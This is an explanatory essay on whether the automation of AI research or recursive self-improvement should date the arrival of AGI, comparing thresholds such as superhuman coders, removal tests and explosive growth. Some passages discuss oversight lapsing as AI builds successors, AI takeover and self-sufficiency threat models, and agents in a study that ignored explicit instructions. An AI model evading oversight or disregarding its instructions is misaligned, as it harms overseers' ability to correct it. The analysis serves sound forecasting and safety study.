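# Recursive self-improvement as a marker for the arrival of AGI, and the problem of finding a threshold in gradual automation

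## What AGI, recursive self-improvement and automated AI research mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which is then better at making AI. For decades, most writers on the subject expected RSI to begin once someone had built a machine at least as intelligent as its makers. But AI systems now write most of the code at some of the companies that develop them, and people still disagree about whether those systems are AGI. Some people therefore propose dating the arrival of AGI to the point when AI does most AI research, or improves itself, though others criticize this proposal. In this debate, "AI research" covers all the research and engineering that go into making better models, which many authors call "AI R&D".

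### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. A company makes one by running a learning algorithm over a very large amount of data on many thousands of chips. The computation used is called training compute. More compute, better data or a better algorithm will produce a more capable model.

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by the compute it saves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The paper's simplest measure is the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700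 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Estimates of the efficiency gain across the whole process of building a model, including the stages after the first large training run, range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. The range is wide partly because nobody outside the companies that build recent models knows how much compute went into them.

Staff improve algorithms by thinking of changes and testing them, and the tests also use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not contribute directly to a public product.

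AI contributes most directly to the search for better algorithms. A model can write the code for an experiment, launch it, read the results and suggest what to try next, work that staff would otherwise do. It can also help generate and grade training data. It cannot supply chips, and running a finished model uses chips that could otherwise go to research (this use is called inference compute). Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, but this feedback depends on customers, chip factories and power supplies, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower.

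Even within algorithms, AI will probably help with some improvements more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where checking a result takes few resources, as when a programmer can time a model to see whether it runs faster. They expect smaller gains where checking takes more, as with a new architecture. Some improvements are also limited in size. Code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

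The other inputs to AI progress have been growing fast without help from AI. The stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Rapid progress alone is therefore not evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

### Why people who share a definition of AGI still disagree

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites a 1997 definition based on whether a system can be used in place of human intelligence in industrial or military operations. Google DeepMind proposed a scale of five levels in 2023. People who accept OpenAI's definition can still disagree about how to apply it, for example to programming.

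*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Suppose two people believe this figure and accept OpenAI's definition of AGI. One lists what a software engineer did in 2023 (writing code, hunting for bugs, running tests) and observes that a machine now does most of it, and faster. She thinks the condition holds, at least for programming. Her colleague replies that people at Anthropic still choose the goals, which is the work the company expects of its most senior staff, and that a system that waits for somebody to give it a goal is not "highly autonomous".

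Both have the facts right, but they disagree about how much autonomy is enough and how to measure "most" work. One could count tasks, hours or wages. One could also count jobs as they were before AI, or as they are now that people have moved to work that machines do badly. If one counts current jobs, the target moves further away as the machines improve. These problems arise even for a single occupation, and the definition covers the whole economy.

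The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, wrote that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used almost the same definition but added the condition that the systems be able to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. The companies probably added the figure because they did not trust the wording alone to settle the matter.

### From a program that rewrites itself to a laboratory that uses its own models

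The idea behind RSI is older than the name. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

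"Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's argument shows only that the machine could make one better machine. An explosion also requires each gain in intelligence to bring a large enough gain in the ability to design the next machine. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated a premise of this sort explicitly and called it the "proportionality thesis". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives an example of how it can fail, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Applied to its own code, the program might gain 20 percent in speed the first time, 3 percent the second time, and nothing after a few more rounds.

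Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. In a chapter published in 2007, he described a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and modify itself. This single program would read its own code, find a better way to write it, and use its improved abilities to do the same again. Yampolskiy applied the term strictly, only to systems that improve their own ability to improve. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but adding more memory of an existing kind would not. He also observed that little of the original code might survive several rounds, which makes it hard to say what the "self" refers to. He wrote that no working software of this type was known to exist in 2015.

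The process at AI companies in 2026 looks rather different. Staff use the current model to write code and run experiments for the next model, then switch to that one when it is ready. The current model's abilities lie in a vast collection of numbers set during training, and it does not improve itself by changing these numbers one at a time. If anything here improves itself, it is the company as a whole, including its people and chips. Yampolskiy classed such mixed teams of people and AI as "indirect" RSI, though he hesitated to call it self-improvement if the scientists themselves did not change.

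Anthropic divides the making of a model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). In June 2026, it reported that Claude could take an engineering goal and work out the method for itself, and could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Claude still had large gaps in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

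An improvement loop that includes people can still compound, because a model that makes the staff faster helps them build the next model sooner. The loop can also be held up by the work people still have to do. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

### Two senses of RSI, and what automation adds

In *Import AI 460*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) names the two pictures "maximalist" and "prosaic" RSI. In maximalist RSI, an AI is "smart enough to autonomously design its own successor". This idea descends from Yudkowsky's seed AI, although the seed AI rewrote itself instead of training a successor. Prosaic RSI, which leaves the labs' staff in their jobs, is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves".

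Anthropic uses the maximalist definition. *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro, reserves the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet". In his newsletter that same month, Clark wrote that the evidence he had gathered at Anthropic supported the idea that prosaic RSI had started there. He called the evidence suggestive, not conclusive, and said he had yet to see AI come up with the kind of idea that changes the direction of the field. The two statements draw on the same data and are consistent because they use different definitions of RSI, but a reader who saw only one would get an incomplete picture of Clark's view.

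Many readers met only one of these senses. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the phrase spread across social media after Anthropic's publication. OpenAI wrote that it too saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, which is unsurprising in the prosaic sense but would be startling in the maximalist one. Sceptics answered that coding agents directed and evaluated by engineers are very different from agents that run the whole process. In much of this exchange, people were using the term in different senses.

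Others use the term RSI even more loosely. A research note from METR (2026) found that some people use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, while some reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth and others for full autonomy. The note's two writers decided not to use RSI as a technical term. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with other economists, instead uses "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and compute.

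Automated AI research is distinct from both AGI and recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" once AI can, by itself, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might still employ researchers after that point, because it was slow to change or because a regulator required it. Full automation also doesn't guarantee that research will speed up. Progress could still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if experiments have to wait for chips. Research may also speed up considerably long before AI could replace a laboratory's human researchers.

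### Four measures, and why fast researchers do not mean equally fast progress

Most of the evidence about these questions comes in four kinds of number.

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, into one score, so that researchers can compare models released at different times. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and found that growth in the best score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. The group noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

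A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic reports that, on METR's measure, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours two years later.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers do their whole job with AI than without it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job.

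The pace of progress is the rate at which model capabilities improve, compared with a stated earlier period. People often confuse it with labour uplift, but the two can differ widely.

Suppose AI makes everyone at a laboratory four times as fast, while the supply of chips grows exactly as planned. The staff have ideas four times as quickly, but they still need chips to test them. A common simplification gives labour and experiments equal weight, so that the rate at which algorithms improve follows the square root of each:

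rate of algorithmic improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Four times the labour then doubles the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose also that, before AI helped, half of the growth in capability came from better algorithms and half from more training compute. Only the algorithmic half doubles, so a fourfold uplift in labour makes capability grow at ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 times the old pace.

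In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) does the same kind of calculation in reverse. She starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that recent progress at the company was about twice as fast as before. She reckons that to double the pace through better algorithms alone, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast, and she squares that to get a labour uplift of four to nine. She then raises the figure to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and later ones take more work. An uplift of ten, as she uses the term, is equivalent to giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day. Ten researchers in place of one would achieve less, because they would have to divide the work and coordinate.

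Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the square root. If labour counted for one third in the discovery of algorithms and experiments for two thirds, tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement would require an uplift of 27 instead of nine.

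## Should the arrival of AGI be dated by self-improvement?

The proposal to date AGI by self-improvement rests on three premises, which different people hold.

1. Ability tests do not settle the question, because AI systems keep passing them and people go on disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived. Steve Newman described this pattern in 2023, in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*.
2. What matters is when progress stops depending on people. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, describes AI research with no human involvement as a Rubicon, beyond which the future becomes almost impossible to forecast.
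3. AI research is the work whose automation changes the speed of everything after it. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, expected its automation to be probably the most important thing to happen in AI in 2026.

We should watch for the date when AI research no longer needs people and treat it as the arrival of AGI.

### How well the premises support the conclusion

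In the cycle Newman describes, somebody proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, and somebody else writes a program that passes it. People can see how the program works, so they decide that the test never required intelligence. This happened with chess and then with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Newman blames the habit of replacing a hard question with one that is easier to grade. For example, GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs.

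Newer tests have not ended the argument about AGI either. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, the best score rose from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Clark. Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. She attributes this disagreement to the jaggedness of AI abilities, which are very strong in some areas and weak in others. If they had risen evenly, the various definitions of AGI might all have been met at about the same time.

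The premise about dependence on people goes back to Good, who called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Cunningham). Clark also worries about oversight. Suppose a method for making an AI behave as intended is 99.9 percent accurate, and each generation of AI builds the next. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95 percent after 50 generations and 61 percent after 500. People who check each generation could catch some of the errors, so it matters when they stop checking.

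Ball singled out AI research because it produces better AI. He expected each leading laboratory's "workforce" to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems whose only objective would be to make themselves smarter. Automating AI research could therefore bring forward the automation of much other work, such as accountancy.

These are good reasons to watch AI research closely, but they don't show that AGI arrives when that research is automated. Whether it does depends on what people use the word for. Toner finds two main uses. Some people say "AGI" to predict a phase change, after which things will be very different, and others use it to say that AI still has a long way to improve. Automated research is a reasonable substitute for AGI in the first use, but not in the second. It is also a poor substitute for anyone who means a machine that can do whatever a person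 can.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that Ball had recently described Claude Opus 4.5 as basically AGI, or at least as meeting OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, but if Ball was right, AGI arrived while people were still doing a good deal of AI research, and the proposed marker would date it too late.

### Self-improvement without generality, and the reverse

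An AI might be able to improve AI without being good at much else. Clark argues that most progress in AI comes from unglamorous engineering, in which researchers make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Ideas that change the direction of the field, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), are rare. He therefore thinks that even a fairly uncreative AI could push the field forward, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

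Claude Opus 4.5 shows how uneven these abilities can be. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that, when given the task of speeding up the code for training a small language model, it made the code 16.5 times faster on average. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Yet Cotra denied that the same model was AGI because it could not do some useful things people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit.

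Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their economic model by dividing AI capabilities into two kinds. "Narrow" capabilities help find better algorithms, and "broad" capabilities raise output in the wider economy. Better algorithms improve the narrow capabilities, which help find still better algorithms. This loop can speed up without help from the broad capabilities.

Better algorithms also improve the broad capabilities, but by an amount that may change over time. If practical work such as nursing or selling depends on data that nobody has collected, each improvement in algorithms might help with those jobs less than the last. AI research could then accelerate while the rest of the economy changed little.

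Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but say it could become broad if a system working to raise its benchmark scores discovered algorithms that learn from few examples and keep learning while in use. Such algorithms would help with many kinds of work.

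The case for using RSI to date AGI depends on this spread from narrow to broad ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it to happen quickly. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes his prediction from November 2026 that the world is "a couple of months away" from AIs as good as the best humans at AI research. Patel thinks these will lead, by 2030 or earlier, to AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Even on this forecast, the two events could be about three years apart, so using the first to date AGI would mean announcing it before AI was general.

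Generality could also come before self-improvement. An AI that could do any desk job as well as a person would still have to wait for chips to test its ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a shortage of chips to run the automated researchers could slow self-improvement too. Ball adds that while chips are scarce, somebody has to decide which projects get them, and he expects this bargaining to be much harder to automate than coding.

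Ball also gives an example in which human researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by 400 percent a year. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would raise this to 4,000 percent, which he thinks unlikely. Automated researchers might instead double the rate to 800 percent, or raise it only to 480 percent because people were already finding most of the practical gains. In that last case, AI could be doing nearly all the research and might satisfy many definitions of AGI, while algorithms improved only a fifth faster than before.

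The arrival of automated research would therefore not show that AI had become general. Whether progress has accelerated also has to be checked separately, because the arrival of general AI would not show it.

### Is RSI any easier to define?

When OpenAI published two pieces about RSI in September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) commented, "I think it's their new AGI". One objection to using RSI as a marker is that people use the term for different things, as they do with AGI. In 2026, Axios used it for two abilities, either of which an AI could have without the other. In January, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applied it to models that "learn as they go". In September, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) defined it as the ability of a model to build better versions of itself without human guidance.

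The best reply is to stop using the term "AGI" and describe the event itself. Applying OpenAI's definition of AGI means examining most of the economy, whereas finding out whether AI research still needs people means examining one kind of work at a few companies, which keep records of it. The question is also fairly definite, since one can ask how much of the research would continue if the people left.

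OpenAI's research was not fully automated in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy systems. More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

It is harder to say when AI does "most" of the research, because the target moves, as it does for AGI. Newman met this problem when he considered measuring AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it could resolve. AI would soon close every request it could handle, so its score would stay near zero. David Glazer suggested to him measuring the share of closed requests that AI had resolved without human help. The equivalent for AI research would be to look back at the work that went into a finished model.

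Outsiders would have trouble doing this. Ball expects the automation of AI research to happen almost entirely out of public view, and doubts that it will be a single recognisable event. I think the reply answers the charge of vagueness, at least for complete automation, but the public would still depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, partly because something in any improvement loop has to judge whether a change made things better. For code, a program can often do this, and developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can verify. He argues that these gains don't show that models are improving at the other skills they would need for self-improvement, such as recognising when a line of research has failed.

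Salvaggio also worries that agents copied from one model may converge on the same choices because they have all had the same training. He compares the result to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker.

His main evidence is a study from the summer of 2026. The researchers, a core team at Princeton with co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe it in Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies without seeing the papers, and the human researchers graded them. According to Salvaggio, the agents could do the engineering but did not change course when an approach had obviously failed. They also ignored explicit instructions, including how much time to spend on exploration. This is good evidence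 about unattended agents in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about agents that work with staff, who can tell them to start again.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) may not need a "self" to serve as a marker for AGI. Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, argues in AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that the older picture of a single intelligence improving itself is wrong about the mechanism. He says improvement comes from networks of many tools that each make some part of research easier. An online post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls the replacement of human researchers by AI ones "easy RSI" and reserves "hard RSI" for an AI that rebuilds itself with the same memories and goals, so only hard RSI requires an AI that persists through the change.

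Salvaggio's question still matters because the answer depends on which activities one counts. Scribner reports that OpenAI has largely automated the training of new experimental models, while people direct the experiments. The company may be close to the threshold if only running experiments counts. It is further away if choosing research questions also counts, and further still if making the chips and running the power stations do too. Anyone who announces a date should say which of these activities they included.

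### Will most of the value come from elsewhere?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett stated a different objection in the title of a 2025 essay, *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D*. Most people do not work in research, so AI could transform the economy by spreading through ordinary jobs while AI researchers are still employed. Somebody waiting for the automation of research would miss this change. They could also make the opposite mistake and announce the arrival of AGI when research had been automated but most people's work had hardly changed.

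Erdil and Barnett had considered the feedback loop. Their essay describes a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips improve their own algorithms, so that more of them can run on the same chips. They say this might become possible if AI could automate its own software research.

A defender of the marker can accept Erdil and Barnett's view of where AI's value will come from and reply that the marker is about timing. Even if nine-tenths of that value eventually comes from ordinary jobs, automated research could determine whether it arrives in five years or thirty. This is a fair reply if better algorithms make AI more useful in ordinary jobs. If progress stays narrow, though, Erdil and Barnett are right to focus on those jobs, and a government worried about unemployment should study employment directly.

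### Other markers, and the decisions they serve

Toner recommends that people who expect a phase change name the milestone they think will trigger it, and explain why. She links fully automated AI research to a possible intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as humans to massive, permanent job losses. This seems to me better than looking for one date that suits everybody, since people need dates for different decisions.

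Automated AI research is most relevant to decisions about supervising AI companies. Anthropic argues that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, how people secure them, monitor them and shape their behaviour will matter much more. A company or regulator that uses this marker has to act before automation is complete, because there may be little time to add safeguards afterwards.

Cotra's preferred milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with chips, power stations, robots and factories, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and the wafers into chips, and cope with surprises such as geomagnetic storms. It is not enough for AI to be capable of this in principle. If people still maintained the power stations and no robots were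 ready to take over, the milestone might not have been reached.

Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also end their own existence, so the milestone bears directly on the risk of extinction. But she points out that AIs might take control while still relying on people for physical work, and says that nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place.

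In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. He thinks robots need far better hands and must become cheap to repair. He also stresses tacit knowledge, which workers have never written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there.

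Cotra replies that companies will have a financial reason to train AI on this know-how, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also suggests weaker milestones, such as an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks the number would be more like tens of millions, so they at least disagree about something specific. Cotra expects one or more of these weaker milestones to be more directly useful to policymakers.

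In 2021, the writer Holden Karnofsky proposed another marker, PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). In the wording Cunningham records, PASTA means AI able to take over essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up" progress in science and technology. It can be one system or many.

PASTA covers much more than AI research, since it includes the human work behind new drugs, materials and machines. It would therefore be a more useful marker for a government preparing for a rapid increase in inventions, some of them dangerous. Faster progress in one narrow area of research would not be enough to reach it. Even PASTA would not make every invention arrive quickly, because some steps take time no matter who performs them. Clark gives the example of drug trials, which cannot run faster than the physical world allows.

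Economists have proposed markers based on growth. William Nordhaus defined a "Singularity" as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, and Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year. At 20 percent, the economy doubles in just under four years, and at 30 percent in a little over two and a half. A later definition, by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, requires output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a deep recession would not count.

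Growth thresholds suit decisions about taxes, pensions and public debt, which depend on how much an economy produces, and national statisticians already collect the figures. But they would probably be a late sign of a change in AI research, and a narrow acceleration might never reach them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Toner also doubts that every large transformation would show up in economic figures, and suggests watching for physical changes, such as a tenfold rise in civilisation's energy output every year.

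## Writing a definition that can be tested

Anyone who dates AGI by the automation of AI research has to say how much automation is enough. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), Cotra observes that the wording matters more as the event comes closer. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median estimate of the time remaining. Researchers and companies use at least seven kinds of threshold, which differ in how strict they are and in what evidence would show that AI had crossed them.

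### Counting AI's share of the work

The simplest threshold is that AI does most of the work. "Most" could mean just over half or nearly all, like the 99% in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of merged code is one such measure.

A count of tasks can cover more of the research, but somebody first has to divide the research into tasks. The researcher Tom Davidson did this for work on AI software and chips, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes its own and earlier models. He then estimated how much more computation, adjusted for better algorithms, it would take to go from AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks to AI that can do them all.

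Neither count shows what limits the pace of research. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week coding and half choosing experiments and studying the results. If AI did all the coding instantly, its share of the code would be 100 percent, but she could finish at most twice as many projects. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Kwa makes a similar objection to treating Anthropic's code figures as a measure of research.

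The shares are also easy to change without changing the research. Splitting coding into ten tasks while leaving "decide what to try next" as one raises AI's share of the tasks. AI's share of the code also rises when it writes code that nobody would have paid a person to write. If staff write 200 lines, as they always did, and AI adds 800 lines of optional charts and extra tests, AI has written 80 percent of the code without replacing anyone.

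### Removing the people, or the AI

Cotra avoids this counting by considering what would happen to output if one side disappeared. Her example is farming. Tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously, but if people stopped farming, the machines would sit idle and output would fall by 100 percent. She defines three milestones, which apply to any sector of the economy:

- Adequacy is "the very first time the hit from removing humans is smaller than 100%". Machines can make some progress alone, however slowly.
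- Parity is "the first point when getting rid of the AIs slows down progress" more than getting rid of all the people would.
- Supremacy is the point at which "productivity in a given sector would actually increase from removing humans". Chess has reached it, since a person can add nothing to a strong chess program except by deferring to it.

In her predictions for 2026, Cotra had already used a removal test to define the "full automation" of AI research. The leading AI company passes if firing all its technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 percent. She calls that number "pretty arbitrary" and places it somewhat beyond parity. In principle, a company could pass the test before reaching parity. If it made 2.0 units of progress with both people and AI, 1.6 without people and 1.7 without AI, firing the staff would slow progress by 20 percent and removing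 the AI would slow it by only 15 percent. That is unlikely, though, because such a company would gain very little from having people and AI work together.

AI research could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. In April 2026 Cotra thought it probably hadn't yet. She expected that if huge teams of agents replaced the staff, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she would not have been very surprised to be wrong. Agents could already run for a long time, give instructions to other agents and leave one another notes, so tens of thousands of them, writing a lot of terrible code, might advance the field slightly over the course of several years.

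Nobody is likely to find out when AI first becomes adequate to take over a company's research, because a company with barely adequate AI has no reason to hand the research over. It would fall behind its competitors while it waited for the result. The company would try only when AI was good enough to make the handover worthwhile, which would be well after it became adequate. Anyone who wanted a date for adequacy would have to estimate it in retrospect.

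The other removal tests are also hard to run, since a company will not dismiss its researchers for a test. It could instead give a group of agents a fixed share of its chips and keep people out of their work, but the result would depend on the length of the trial. Agents that start with a queue of well-chosen experiments could look productive for a month and then run out of good ideas. If the company removed the AI instead, its engineers would need time to adjust.

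It also matters which AI the company removes, because programmers used simpler AI tools long before they used agents. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) therefore compares a week of research that uses AI with the number of weeks the same progress would take with "no post-2024 AIs". The company isn't allowed to add much compute in either case.

### Superhuman coders and researchers

The same two forecasters, who work at the AI Futures Project, also define thresholds by the job that AI could do. Their "superhuman coder" does the coding part of AI research, such as writing and running experiments. An AI company must be able to use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 agents for each of its human researchers, and the agents must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with 500 researchers would need 15,000 agents, averaging a month of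 the best coder's work per day.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must meet the same requirements across the best human researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments. One could test the coder by timing it against people on a large set of tasks. Testing the researcher would take much longer, because finding out whether its ideas are good may require months of computing time.

The AI Futures Project has since changed its definition of SAR. Under the December 2025 version, a SAR must be able to take over the coding and be as good at "research taste" (choosing directions and experiments, and learning from the results) as a staff whose members all matched the company's top researcher. This version drops the requirements for 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies. Cunningham's collection gives the older wording under the December 2025 heading, apparently by mistake.

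By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were describing SAR in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as roughly a removal test. A company has a SAR when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. This is close to Cotra's parity, but with a much stronger human team. SAR forecasts from early 2025 and late 2026 are therefore about different events, and the one forecast in late 2026 is easier to reach.

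Whether an AI meets these definitions depends on its weakest skill. One participant in the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* pointed out that a SAR has to outperform people even at any task that would otherwise hold up the research. An AI that is brilliant at everything except noticing a flawed experiment does not qualify, although it might already have changed the pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold and algorithmic progress about fivefold, before any SAR existed. METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, saying that its argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

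The original definition also depends on how many researchers and chips the company has. If the company halves its research staff, it needs only half as many agents to satisfy the "30 times as many" condition. If it buys more chips, 5 percent of its compute will run more agents. Either change could make the same AI qualify as a superhuman coder.

### A substitute for any remote worker

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduced the term ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They describe such systems as "being able to substitute for any remote R&D workers" at the leading AI companies. The AI does not have to outperform the best researcher, install chips or repair a cooling system. A company could test for ASARA by giving AI the job of each kind of remote employee in turn and comparing the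 results with the employee's.

The result of a comparison between AI and human researchers could depend on how long they are given. In March 2025 Eth and Davidson noted that AI could outperform experts on some AI research tasks when both had two hours, but that the experts did better when both had more time. A fair test of whether AI can do a researcher's job would have to last as long as a research project.

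It is harder to decide whether "any" worker means any one worker or all of them together. An AI that replaces one person has colleagues who can catch its mistakes and tell it when to stop. If AI takes every job, those colleagues are copies of the same AI, which may miss the same mistakes. So AI could succeed at replacing each worker in separate trials and still fail to run the laboratory.

Another Forethought paper, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, defines ASARA more strictly, as AI that can replace each researcher with "30 equally capable AI systems each thinking 30X human speed". Simply multiplying the two numbers gives 900 times the labour, and this definition is close to that of the original SAR. Under the first definition, a company could qualify by replacing its researchers one for one, at the same speed and cost, and might get no acceleration. Eth and Davidson expected companies to be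 able to run far more AI researchers than that soon after ASARA arrived, but their definition doesn't require it.

### An AI that builds its successor unaided

Anthropic's definition of RSI requires an AI to build its successor fully autonomously. Clark has used slightly weaker wording, describing AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" (quoted in Cunningham). The obvious test is to give an AI chips, data and one instruction, leave it alone, and see whether it produces a better model.

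"Unaided" is hard to define because human guidance comes in degrees. OpenAI's systems do not meet Scribner's standard of improvement "without human guidance", since people direct their experiments. But one researcher might tell an agent to try six particular settings, another to find the best settings, and a third to make the next model better than the last. All three have given guidance, though the third has left almost all the research to the agent. If even the third instruction counts as help, then to meet the standard, an AI would have to decide for itself to build a successor, which would be much more alarming.

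"Successor" needs a definition too. A copy with one trivial fix is literally a better model, so the definition should state a minimum improvement. Salvaggio's question about the "self" also applies, because if agents based on several different models build the new one together, it is unclear which of them has built its own successor. Neither Anthropic's wording nor Clark's includes a time limit. An AI that took ten years to make an improvement its makers could make in six months would still qualify, even though that pace is far too slow for an intelligence explosion.

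### A multiple of an earlier pace

A definition can also measure how fast the models improve, regardless of who does the work. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote one of the most careful definitions of this kind for a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. They asked respondents about a threefold acceleration, in which some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

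They measured progress by growth in "effective compute", meaning how much more compute the developers of an earlier model would have needed to match a later one, using their existing algorithms and about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

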